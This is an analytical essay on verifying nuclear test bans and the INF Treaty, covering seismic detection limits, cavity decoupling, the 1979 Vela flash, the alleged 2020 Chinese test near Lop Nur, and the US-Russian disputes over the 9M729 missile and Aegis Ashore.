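The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of more than 300 certified monitoring facilities. The CTBTO (2026) says the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The usual ways of recognising a test are all less reliable for smaller explosions.

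Location and depth can rule out a test quickly. Many earthquakes start ten kilometres or more underground, deeper than anyone can place a bomb. Seismologists estimate depth from the short delay between the wave that travels directly to a station and an echo that first bounces off the surface above the source. In a small event, the echo disappears in the background noise. On 22 June 2020, the day of the alleged Chinese test, an earthquake of about magnitude 4 struck elsewhere in western China. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reports that the CTBTO's bulletin lists its depth as zero. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, cite an American figure of 10 kilometres for what is evidently the same event. Both numbers are probably default values that analysts enter when they cannot measure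 the depth.

A weak event may also be detected at only one station. Analysts then estimate its distance from the time between the arrival of the P waves and that of the slower S waves, which shake the ground from side to side, and its direction from how the waves cross the station's sensors. At a distance of 720 kilometres, an error of 5 degrees in direction shifts the estimated location by 63 kilometres (720 × tan 5°). Each second of error in the time between arrivals shifts it by roughly 10 kilometres.

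The ratio of P to S waves helps seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces mostly P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger S waves. But an earthquake can send strong P waves and weak S waves towards a particular station, so seismologists need readings from several directions. Signals from small events may also barely rise above the noise. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) reports that this made the ratio unreliable for the smallest events near North Korea's test site.

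Surface waves have the same limitation. A shallow earthquake produces stronger surface waves than an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) used this difference to identify a Chinese explosion at Lop Nur in October 1993, but they could not measure any surface waves from a small earthquake aftershock that month.

Seismologists can also compare a new event with old ones from the same area. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Chinese site resembled earlier earthquakes more than past nuclear tests. The 2020 event had a magnitude of 2.75, so it moved the ground about a hundredth as much.

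Only radioactive material can prove directly that an explosion was nuclear. Fission produces xenon-133, a gas that can seep out through cracks in the rock. Its half-life is 5.2 days, so only about 2 per cent is left after a month. A small, deep explosion may leak nothing. The CTBTO's network found no radioactive gas after North Korea's 2009 test, although its seismometers had recorded the explosion clearly.

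Satellite images show drilling, new tunnels and cables, but a state can prepare a small test inside an existing tunnel. Images also rarely reveal what the work is for. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the Berlin research institute SWP, describes extensive construction at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024 but notes similar building at the American and Russian test sites.

### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

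A state can deliberately weaken a test's seismic signal by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. A bomb in a tightly packed hole crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and presses on them too gently to break the rock, so much less energy leaves as seismic waves. The decoupling factor is the true yield divided by the yield inferred from the signal.

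The United States tried the method in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, in a test called Sterling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises a 2012 report by the American National Academies. According to that report, the highest factor on record is 70, also from a salt dome, and hard rock would probably give only 20 to 40. Long, tunnel-like cavities are less effective still, and Kitov gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in them.

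The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield. Kitov estimates that hiding about 1 kiloton takes a cavity with a radius of roughly 20 metres, or about 33,500 cubic metres. If the cavity cut the apparent yield by a factor of 20, a 10-kiloton bomb would look like a 500-tonne one, at the edge of the network's stated range. But by the same scaling, its cavity would need a radius of about 43 metres (20 × ∛10). Crews would have to remove and hide the rock, and radioactive gas might still escape through cracks, though thick salt seals much better than hard rock.

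Decoupling also makes an accusation harder to refute. If an accuser claims that a state muffled its test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a weak signal no longer counts against the charge, and missing evidence can look like concealment. The accuser should therefore have some evidence that the cavity exists.

### The double flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979, an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The United States had launched the Vela satellites to look for nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, which a 1963 treaty had banned along with underwater tests.

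A nuclear explosion in air flashes twice. The fireball shines for about a millisecond before its shock wave heats the surrounding air enough to make it opaque, hiding the fireball. A second, longer flash follows as the air cools and clears. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes that proved to be nuclear explosions. The 1979 signal suggested a yield of about 2 or 3 kilotons.

Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT to examine the evidence. The satellite carried two light sensors whose readings should have kept a nearly fixed ratio for a distant flash, but the ratio changed during the second flash. The panel inferred that the source might have been close to the satellite, perhaps sunlight reflected by particles that a tiny meteoroid had knocked loose. The satellites had also recorded many unexplained light signals over the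 years, and one of them might resemble a bomb's signal by chance. There was also no confirmed fallout, because the New Zealand laboratory that first reported some could not verify it. In 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out.

Others in the American government disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory studied underwater sounds that seemed to come from near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica, and thought they were evidence of a nuclear explosion. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb at sea near South Africa.

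In 2017 and 2018, Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer re-examined the case with newly declassified documents. They pointed out that the two sensors had also disagreed during the second flash of confirmed explosions seen by the same satellite, although the disagreement had begun later in the flash. They argued that a meteoroid was an unlikely cause, because most of the debris would have flown out of the sensors' view. They also cited iodine-131 found in the thyroids of some Australian sheep that had grazed where the wind could have carried fallout from the suspected site. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so it must have been produced recently.

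The case for a real test is therefore stronger than it was in 1980. The light, the sound and the iodine are separate kinds of evidence, and all three fit an explosion at about the same time and place. They are not conclusive, because much of the sound data is still secret and the iodine turned up in only a few samples. The panel was right to report the odd sensor readings but probably gave them too much weight, so an anomaly may have protected a state that was breaking a treaty. Israel is the most common suspect, perhaps with South African help. Both countries had joined the 1963 treaty, so a test by either would have been a clear violation.

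### The Kara Sea earthquake

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.3 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. Russia had signed the test ban less than a year earlier, and American intelligence had noticed activity at the test site that summer. American officials thought the signal looked like an explosion, and newspapers soon reported that Russia might have conducted a secret test, which the Russian government denied.

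More careful analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. To test a weapon there, Russia would have had to drill into the seabed far from its tunnels and instruments. The seismologists Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim compared the recordings with those of earlier nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya and found that the new event had relatively strong S waves, as earthquakes do. A smaller tremor followed from roughly the same place about four hours later, as expected of an aftershock.

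In November 1997, after consulting outside experts, the CIA accepted that the event had taken place at sea and was unrelated to the activity at the test site. The activity was real, but analysts had wrongly linked it to an earthquake.

A tightly packed explosion of magnitude 3.3 would have had a yield of only about 30 tonnes, according to the Semipalatinsk formula for estimating yield from magnitude. Seismologists could still identify the event because they had sensitive stations in northern Europe and good recordings of past tests for comparison. The CTBTO's threshold of 500 tonnes is therefore a general figure, and seismologists can sometimes detect much smaller explosions in areas they know well. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin which suggests that such comparisons might reveal explosions of a few tonnes at known test sites.

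### The event near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of secret testing. His speech appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). DiNanno said that China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests", had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He gave only one date, 22 June 2020. He also said that the Chinese military had concealed the tests because it knew they broke "test ban commitments".

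The speech contained no measurements and gave no yield for the 2020 test. The CTBTO still responded on the day of the speech to reports of tests on the 2020 date with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. It said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC. In his view, the signal matched neither an earthquake nor mining, according to a briefing from a disarmament centre in Vienna, VCDNP (2026). NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

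In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned them earlier. The two statements are compatible, however, because an event too small to identify is also not "consistent with" a test in the hundreds of tonnes. Knowing the exact time probably also helped the CTBTO find the events, since its routine bulletin misses many small events in the region. Kitov, who did not know the time, reprocessed three days of data and found 30 events, only one of which was in the bulletin. Twenty of them occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests that many were blasts at mines and other industrial sites. The suspected test also occurred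 within those hours.

#### What the signals show

The CTBTO's approximate coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart. Both positions are more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). If accurate, they would be strong evidence against a test there. But the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a usable signal at only one station, so the errors could be large.

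SWP interprets the two events as an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. This is possible only if the published positions are wrong by tens of kilometres, because both events would have happened in the same place. SWP also describes both events as explosions beneath the test site, but the CTBTO has not called them explosions or placed them there. Two small earthquakes could produce a similar pair.

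NORSAR's own analysis is more cautious. It found strong P waves compared with S waves, which suits an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look the same at a single station. It could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Its estimate of the yield, if the event was an explosion, was 3 to 15 tonnes. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a similar result, about 5 tonnes. To find the yield of a muffled explosion, one has to multiply by a decoupling factor:

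| Assumed setting | Decoupling factor | Implied yield |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly packed in rock | 1 | 3–15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large round cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in a salt dome | 70 | 210–1,050 tonnes |

The seismogram cannot show which row is right. SWP reports an American estimate of 10 tonnes, assumes the explosion took place in a cavity in hard rock, and arrives at 200 to 400 tonnes. It then argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is that large only if China muffled the explosion, and nobody has published evidence of the cavity. Without a cavity, the signal could have come from a few tonnes of chemical explosive.

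Specialists even disagree about the geology of Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is "built into a salt lake". Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock. The decoupling factors for hard rock are the safer choice, because salt on a dry lake bed is not the same as a salt dome hundreds of metres thick.

#### Other evidence and China's denial

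Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They considered this inconclusive, because the site is large and a test in a tunnel might not leave a visible trace. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive gas from the event. By 2026 any radioactive xenon from a test would have decayed, and so would argon-37, another gas that inspectors look for, which has a half-life of 35 days. Longer-lived material would still be in the underground cavity, but inspectors would have to find and drill into it.

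China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. *China* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, adds that the ministry also accused the United States of seeking nuclear hegemony. Donald Trump's order in October 2025 to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries gave Washington a possible motive, and DiNanno mentioned that order just before accusing China of testing. But a government can use a true accusation as a pretext, so the motive is weak evidence about what happened in 2020.

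SWP finds the American charge more credible because Beijing has not offered a convincing alternative explanation. The General Advisory Committee drew the same inference from Soviet silence in 1983, and the inference is no stronger in this case. China could still do more to clear itself, for example by publishing recordings from its own nearby seismometers, which would show far more than those from a station in Kazakhstan.

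Even if the explosion was nuclear, China may not have intended it to be. In a safety test, engineers set off a warhead's conventional explosive at a single point to check that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion. Rodgers and Bermudez recall a 1957 American safety test, Coulomb-C, that unexpectedly produced a nuclear yield equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. A similar accident could explain one nuclear explosion, but not the series of tests that DiNanno alleged.

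China also had reasons to test deliberately. It had conducted only 45 known tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States, and the National Academies thought that tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs. These reasons make the allegation plausible, but the public evidence, including what the United States has released, does not establish it.

### The talks and the Nevada experiment

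Osugi explains that a government suspecting a secret test could ask for clarification or request an on-site inspection only once the test ban treaty is in force. The United States and China have meanwhile held confidential talks on China's nuclear arsenal, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026. According to *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026), the meetings took place alongside multilateral gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and the Americans asked China to respond to the testing allegation.

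In early October, news organisations reported that the talks had covered reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, describe the Trump administration as pushing for them. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN, reports that China first raised the idea. If so, Beijing's position has changed, since it declined an invitation to the Nevada test site under the Biden administration. The visits under discussion were to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, so they might build some trust but could not show what happened near Lop Nur in 2020.

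On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the explosion also used radioactive tracers to help scientists study how gas escapes through rock. Scientists could use the results to re-examine the 2020 recording, but they would still have data from only one station. They would also have to allow for the difference in geology, because Nevada measurements had already misled American analysts about Soviet tests.

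### What counts as a nuclear explosion

Even complete data might not settle every accusation of secret testing. The test ban prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. Scientists can make plutonium release some fission energy without causing what most people would call an explosion.

The usual dividing line is the chain reaction. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is less than 1, the assembly is subcritical and the reaction dies out. At k = 0.9, a single fission leads to about ten in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). If k is greater than 1, the assembly is supercritical and the reaction grows. At k = 1.1, a single fission leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth generation (1.1¹⁰⁰), about a millionth of a second later.

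The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, under which the treaty bans every supercritical experiment, however small, and allows subcritical ones. The country has conducted 34 subcritical tests in Nevada since 1992. Liang writes that the negotiating parties all understood the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the negotiators chose not to define in the treaty which experiments it bans. Both can be right, because negotiators may share an understanding without writing it into the treaty, though an unwritten understanding is easier to dispute later.

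The dispute matters most for hydronuclear experiments, in which the plutonium becomes supercritical so briefly that it may release less energy than the chemical explosive around it. Los Alamos conducted dozens of them during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 without treating them as nuclear tests. A government that wanted to continue such work could argue that such a small release is not an "explosion". Under the American standard, these experiments would violate the treaty once it was in force. Analysts could not distinguish such an experiment from a permitted one using a distant seismometer, because the chemical explosive would produce most of the signal.

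American charges have sometimes left unclear whether a banned test took place. In 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably" carried out "tests or experiments" the year before, wording that covers both banned and permitted work. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, Washington accused Russia in a later report of failing to meet "the U.S. 'zero-yield' standard" but admitted that it did not know how many supercritical tests there had been, "if any".

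The definition matters less at Lop Nur, because a nuclear yield of 10 tonnes would be about 100 billion times the fission energy of a subcritical test, which SWP puts at about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. China has never claimed that the treaty permits a test of that size. The legal basis of the charge is less certain, because China has signed the test ban but not ratified it. A deliberate test could therefore violate only the duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. DiNanno spoke mostly of China's moratorium, which is a political commitment.

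## The 9M729 missile, Aegis Ashore and equipment that fits two descriptions

Unlike the test ban, which leaves its central term undefined, the INF Treaty stated its limits in kilometres and explained how to measure them. The United States and Russia still spent the treaty's last five years accusing each other of violating it, each time over equipment that could have been legal or illegal. Russia flew a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. The missile might have been a naval weapon, which the treaty allowed, or a ground-launched one, which it banned. An American launcher in Romania held missile-defence interceptors, but ships fired cruise missiles from much the same launcher.

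### The range and launcher rules

The treaty required both sides to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Article VI also barred them from producing or flight-testing new ones and from producing launchers for them (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban applied regardless of warhead, but it did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

A cruise missile flies on wings, so it can turn, and its owner can end a test long before the fuel runs out. The negotiators therefore defined its range by how far it could fly on a full tank, rather than by the greatest distance tested, which they used for ballistic missiles such as the RS-26. A cruise missile with fuel for 2,000 kilometres was illegal even if nobody had ever flown it more than 400.

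Article VII also classified missiles and launchers by type. If one missile had a banned range, every missile of its type counted as banned. If a launcher had ever contained or launched a particular ground-launched missile, every launcher of the same type counted as a launcher for that missile.

The same article contained an exemption for naval and air-launched missiles, which engineers often find easier to test on land. Either side could fire one from a fixed launcher at a test site if the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from those for ground-launched missiles. The exemption applied only if the missile's owner did not intend to use it "in a ground-based mode". Outsiders could check the first conditions by looking at the site, but the last depended on intention, as did the space-tracking radar exemption that the Soviet Union had misused at Krasnoyarsk.

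### The American case

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement published by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2018, sets out the charge. Coats said that the Russian design bureau Novator had probably begun developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew it "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Russia had completed the test programme by 2015.

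Taken separately, the long flights were legal if the missile was meant for ships, and the short flights were legal if the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. Together they showed a violation only if Russia had used the same type of missile for both. In that case, the long flights showed its range and the mobile launcher showed that Russia meant to base it on land, so the exemption for naval missiles had never applied.

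The charge therefore depended on identifying the missile, and the United States never published its evidence that the long and short flights involved the same one. The obvious risk was confusing it with the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile also made by Novator, which Russia could lawfully test from a fixed launcher on land. If the long flights were Kalibr tests and the short ones involved a different missile of similar appearance, Russia had not broken the treaty. Coats said instead that Russia had probably counted on its permitted cruise missiles, tested at the same site, to disguise the violation. That is plausible, but the resemblance between the missiles could also have misled analysts, so it supported neither side.

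### How Washington disclosed its evidence

Russia began testing the 9M729 at Kapustin Yar in 2008, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Obama administration began to mention its concerns to members of Congress in late 2011 and raised them with Russia in May 2013, but the public learned the details slowly.

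| Date | What the United States made public |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | A finding that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, without the missile's name or any evidence |
| 2017 compliance report | A list of the kinds of information it had given Russia, including test coordinates and the names of the companies involved, and a statement that the missile was neither the RS-26 nor the older 9M728 |
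| Late 2017 | The missile's Russian name |
| November 2018 | The explanation that Russia had combined long flights from a fixed launcher with short ones from a mobile launcher |

PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, noted that specialists already knew even the missile's name, because someone had leaked it to the American missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis in 2015. Russia knew more than the public did. A statement of the American position carried by The Moscow Times (2019) said Washington had raised the missile with Russian officials more than thirty times and had given them the dates and coordinates of the tests.

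The United States had some reason for caution. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the Americans had detected the violation, much as the Soviet commissioner had once asked which encrypted telemetry the United States could not read. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that, because Russia had divided the tests between two launchers, the Obama administration may also have had no single flight it could present as obvious proof.

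Washington revealed no source or instrument in its 2018 explanation, and Moscow had the test coordinates by 2017 at the latest. It is hard to see what Washington protected by withholding the outline of its case for so long. Before that explanation, outsiders could not tell whether the two governments disagreed about the facts or about the treaty.

The experts consulted in *Russia's Alleged Nuclear Missile Treaty Violation* (Bodner, 2017) had to guess. Pavel Podvig thought that Russia might interpret the treaty differently, and was fairly confident that it had not committed a blatant, deliberate violation. Pyotr Topychkanov of the Carnegie Moscow Center argued that Russia could not secretly test intermediate-range missiles from Kapustin Yar, because it would need the cooperation of a Central Asian state. His argument is good for ballistic missiles but weaker for a cruise missile, which can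 cover a long distance by flying back and forth over a test range.

Allied governments had access to more evidence. The Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation with its own intelligence, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Declares Russia in Violation of Nuclear-Missile Treaty, Threatens Pullout* reported that NATO's foreign ministers backed the American finding in December 2018. Their support made a simple American mistake less likely, though most of them probably relied on the same American data.

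### Russia's denial and the display of January 2019

Russia at first denied the allegations. Barack Obama had raised them in a letter to Vladimir Putin in July 2014, and the two governments had discussed them in the treaty's Special Verification Commission in November 2016. Yet in February 2017 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that nobody had formally notified Russia of a compliance problem. Russia did not acknowledge that the new missile existed until the United States had published its name.

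In November 2018 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov gave a more specific answer, describing the 9M729 as an improved missile for the Iskander system, a family of truck-mounted short-range weapons. He said Russia had fired it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017 and that it had covered less than 480 kilometres.

This did not answer the American charge, because the flight took place about two years after the test programme Coats described had ended, and Ryabkov's figure did not explain the earlier flights from the fixed launcher. According to Coats, Russia refused to answer questions about those flights. A single 480-kilometre flight would also establish the missile's range under the treaty only if the tanks had been full at launch and empty at the end, which nobody outside Russia could check.

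On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry invited foreign military attachés and journalists to see the 9M729. They saw its launch canister and launcher, but not the missile. Officials said the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and a better guidance system, and that it was also heavier and had a slightly shorter range. According to The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025), the new launcher held four missiles, while the old one held two.

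The Russian account was physically possible, since a heavier missile with the same amount of fuel will not fly as far. But the visitors could not see how much fuel the missile held. The canister showed only the missile's maximum possible size, and even without it they could not have seen the tanks or determined the engine's fuel consumption. They also could not tell whether this was the type that had made the long flights. American and NATO officials stayed away and called the display a public relations event. They might have learned something by attending, but nothing on display could have settled the dispute.

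Lewis thought that the 9M729 used the same mobile launcher as other Iskander missiles and called this a "treaty compliance nightmare", because the rule on types would then have made every Iskander launcher illegal. If the four-missile launcher was a separate type, fewer launchers would have been illegal. Article II did not define what made two launchers the same type, and this gap also affected the Russian charge against the United States.

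### Aegis Ashore

The Mk-41 is a block of vertical launch tubes built into the decks of American warships. Crews can load it with several kinds of missile, including SM-3 interceptors for missile defence and Tomahawk cruise missiles for attacking targets on land. Aegis Ashore is a land-based version of the ships' missile-defence system, with a radar and 24 interceptors at each site. The United States opened a site in Romania in May 2016 and planned another in Poland.

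The interceptors were legal, because the treaty exempted missiles developed and tested only against objects above the Earth's surface. Russia objected to the launcher. Stephen Flanagan of the RAND Corporation, summarising Russia's argument for VOA, said the launcher on land was "practically identical" to the one that fired Tomahawks at sea. In Russia's view, that made it a launcher for ground-launched cruise missiles. Russia's foreign ministry called the deployment a "gross violation", according to RFE/RL. The concern had some basis, since the BGM-109G, an American missile the treaty had eliminated, was a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk.

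The United States was slow to answer in public here too. In 2014 the Arms Control Association reported that Washington had not responded and that it was unclear whether the land version would still be able to fire cruise missiles. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, later gave the main American reply, reported in the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. He said that Aegis Ashore might look like the system on a cruiser but did not have the software, fire-control hardware or support equipment to launch a land-attack missile, and that nobody had ever tested it with a Tomahawk.

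The treaty's text favours the American side. Under Article VII, a launcher was banned if it, or another of its type, had contained or launched a ground-launched missile. A Tomahawk fired from a ship was not a ground-launched missile, so decades of launches at sea did not count. Article II defined a cruise missile launcher as a mechanism "for launching" such missiles, which suggests the definition covered what a launcher was meant or used to do, not everything engineers could adapt it to do.

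Russia could answer that a launcher designed for Tomahawks was still "for launching" them after being moved ashore. That was a reasonable reading, though the rules on testing and containing missiles would have been largely unnecessary if capability alone had been enough. The two governments also had a factual dispute over whether the missing equipment prevented a launch. Satellites cannot photograph software, and the United States could install it later, so Russia had to take the American assurance on trust.

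On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a version of the Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon confirmed that the launcher was a Mk-41 but said that the system was not the same as Aegis Ashore.

The test confirmed Russia's claim that a land-based Mk-41 could fire a Tomahawk if it had the right equipment. It did not show whether the launchers in Romania had that equipment or how long it would take to install. The test did not violate the treaty, which had already lapsed. Three weeks earlier it would have been a violation, and the United States would have had to explain under the rule on types why the launchers in Romania belonged to a different type.

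On the public evidence, Aegis Ashore did not violate the treaty. But the United States put a launcher associated with banned missiles on land and asked Russia to rely on differences it could not see. It could have reduced the suspicion fairly easily, for example by inviting Russian inspectors to Romania or by building the land version with a visible and permanent difference.

### Target missiles and armed drones

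Russia made two other charges, and *White House Defends Against Russian Counter-Assertions of INF Violation* (Jacobson and Bradley, 2015) reported that a White House official answered all three in March 2015. The first of the two concerned rockets that the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests. Some of these rockets flew like intermediate-range missiles. According to Sputnik (2019), a Russian state outlet, Washington relied on Article VII, which allowed such rockets for research on objects other than the rockets themselves. The rockets could not use stages from the missiles the treaty had eliminated, and each side could have at most 35 launchers for them, all fixed above ground at declared sites. An interceptor is a separate object from its target, so the targets were legal if the United States met these conditions. At most, it was using a loophole to maintain its experience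 with rockets of this range.

The charge about drones was a real disagreement over interpretation. Article II defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle kept aloft by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and an armed drone fits that definition well. The United States replied that drones were not missiles. The rest of the treaty supports that reply, because it measured a cruise missile's range to its "point of impact", and most armed drones of the time released a separate weapon and flew home. The drafters evidently had one-way weapons in mind but did not write that into the definition.

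### Why mutual inspection failed

The treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, so during the dispute either government could refuse a visit. The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 but made no progress on the missile.

In October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and the fact that China, which was building similar missiles, had never joined. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply. Reuters' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018) quotes the State Department's Andrea Thompson as saying that Russia could get rid of the missile or its launcher, or change the system verifiably so that it no longer exceeded the permitted range.

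American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, the Russians offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly to a banned range. In return, they wanted the United States to show that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and said Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Thompson argued that an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

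She was right about the display Russia offered, because Russia would have chosen the missile and could have picked one with a small tank. A successful demonstration would also not have explained the earlier long flights, which the American side was already sure had happened. But she overstated the limits of inspection in general. If inspectors had picked several missiles at random from the units that operated them, measured the tanks and examined the engines, they could have estimated the range fairly well. The United States apparently did not propose this, so nobody found out whether Russia would have accepted.

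Russian inspectors visiting Romania might have confirmed that the launchers lacked certain equipment that day, but not that they would still lack it a month later. They would have needed repeated visits to check that.

The exchange was also politically difficult. The United States would have had to treat a launcher that had never fired a cruise missile as equivalent to a missile that Russia had already deployed. Russia would have risked showing its accusers a missile that confirmed their case. Inspections could not have resolved Trump's objection about China. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its participation. The treaty ended on 2 August.

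The two charges would have needed very different remedies. To correct a violation involving the 9M729, Russia would have had to give up or rebuild a missile already deployed with several battalions. The United States could have addressed most of the concern about Aegis Ashore by giving Russia access to the sites and perhaps making some modifications, without removing any interceptors.

### The end of the moratorium and the missile's use in Ukraine

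After the treaty ended, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, although Western governments said it had already deployed some 9M729s. On 4 August 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the moratorium. A Ukrainian official quoted in Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) said that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine 23 times between 21 August and the end of October, and twice in 2022.

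Podvig took the timing as a sign that the moratorium had been real. The two launches in 2022 are some evidence against that, if Ukraine identified the missiles correctly. The timing is also hard to reconcile with Russia's old denial, because the moratorium would never have covered the 9M729 if it could fly only 480 kilometres, and Russia would have had no reason to wait.

The most important launch was on 5 October 2025, when a missile hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine. Ukrainian prosecutors said it had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters placed the village over 600 kilometres from Russian territory and saw images of debris marked 9M729. A missile limited to 480 kilometres could not have reached the village unless Russia fired it from Belarus.

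*Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026) includes photographs of fragments from four regions of western Ukraine. Lewis thought they appeared to show the 9M729, and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes considered this highly likely. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in the story being believed. Russia's defence ministry did not comment. The launches have continued, with at least four in one day in February 2026 and a reported strike on Kyiv on 24 May, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

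Fabian Hoffmann, a missile analyst, had already estimated the range from the dimensions that Russia gave in 2019. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, he assumed a missile 6.73 metres long and 51.3 centimetres wide, and calculated that it had room for about 433 litres of fuel, or 407 kilograms. At a cruising speed of 800 kilometres an hour, he estimated that the engine would burn about 188 kilograms an hour:

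Flight time: 407 ÷ 188 ≈ 2.16 hours

Range: 2.16 × 800 ≈ 1,730 kilometres

Hoffmann did not know how much of the missile's body held fuel. But for its range to fall below 500 kilometres, the missile would have had to carry less than 30 per cent of the fuel he allowed for, which would be a strange way to design a cruise missile.

Hoffmann's method also gives a range of about 1,300 kilometres for the older 9M728, which he represents by removing 53 centimetres of fuel tank, yet the United States never accused Russia of breaking the treaty with that missile. Either the 9M728 was illegal too, as Hoffmann suspects, or his method overestimates the space for fuel. His estimate for the 9M729 is therefore better evidence that the missile could have a long range than of what that range was.

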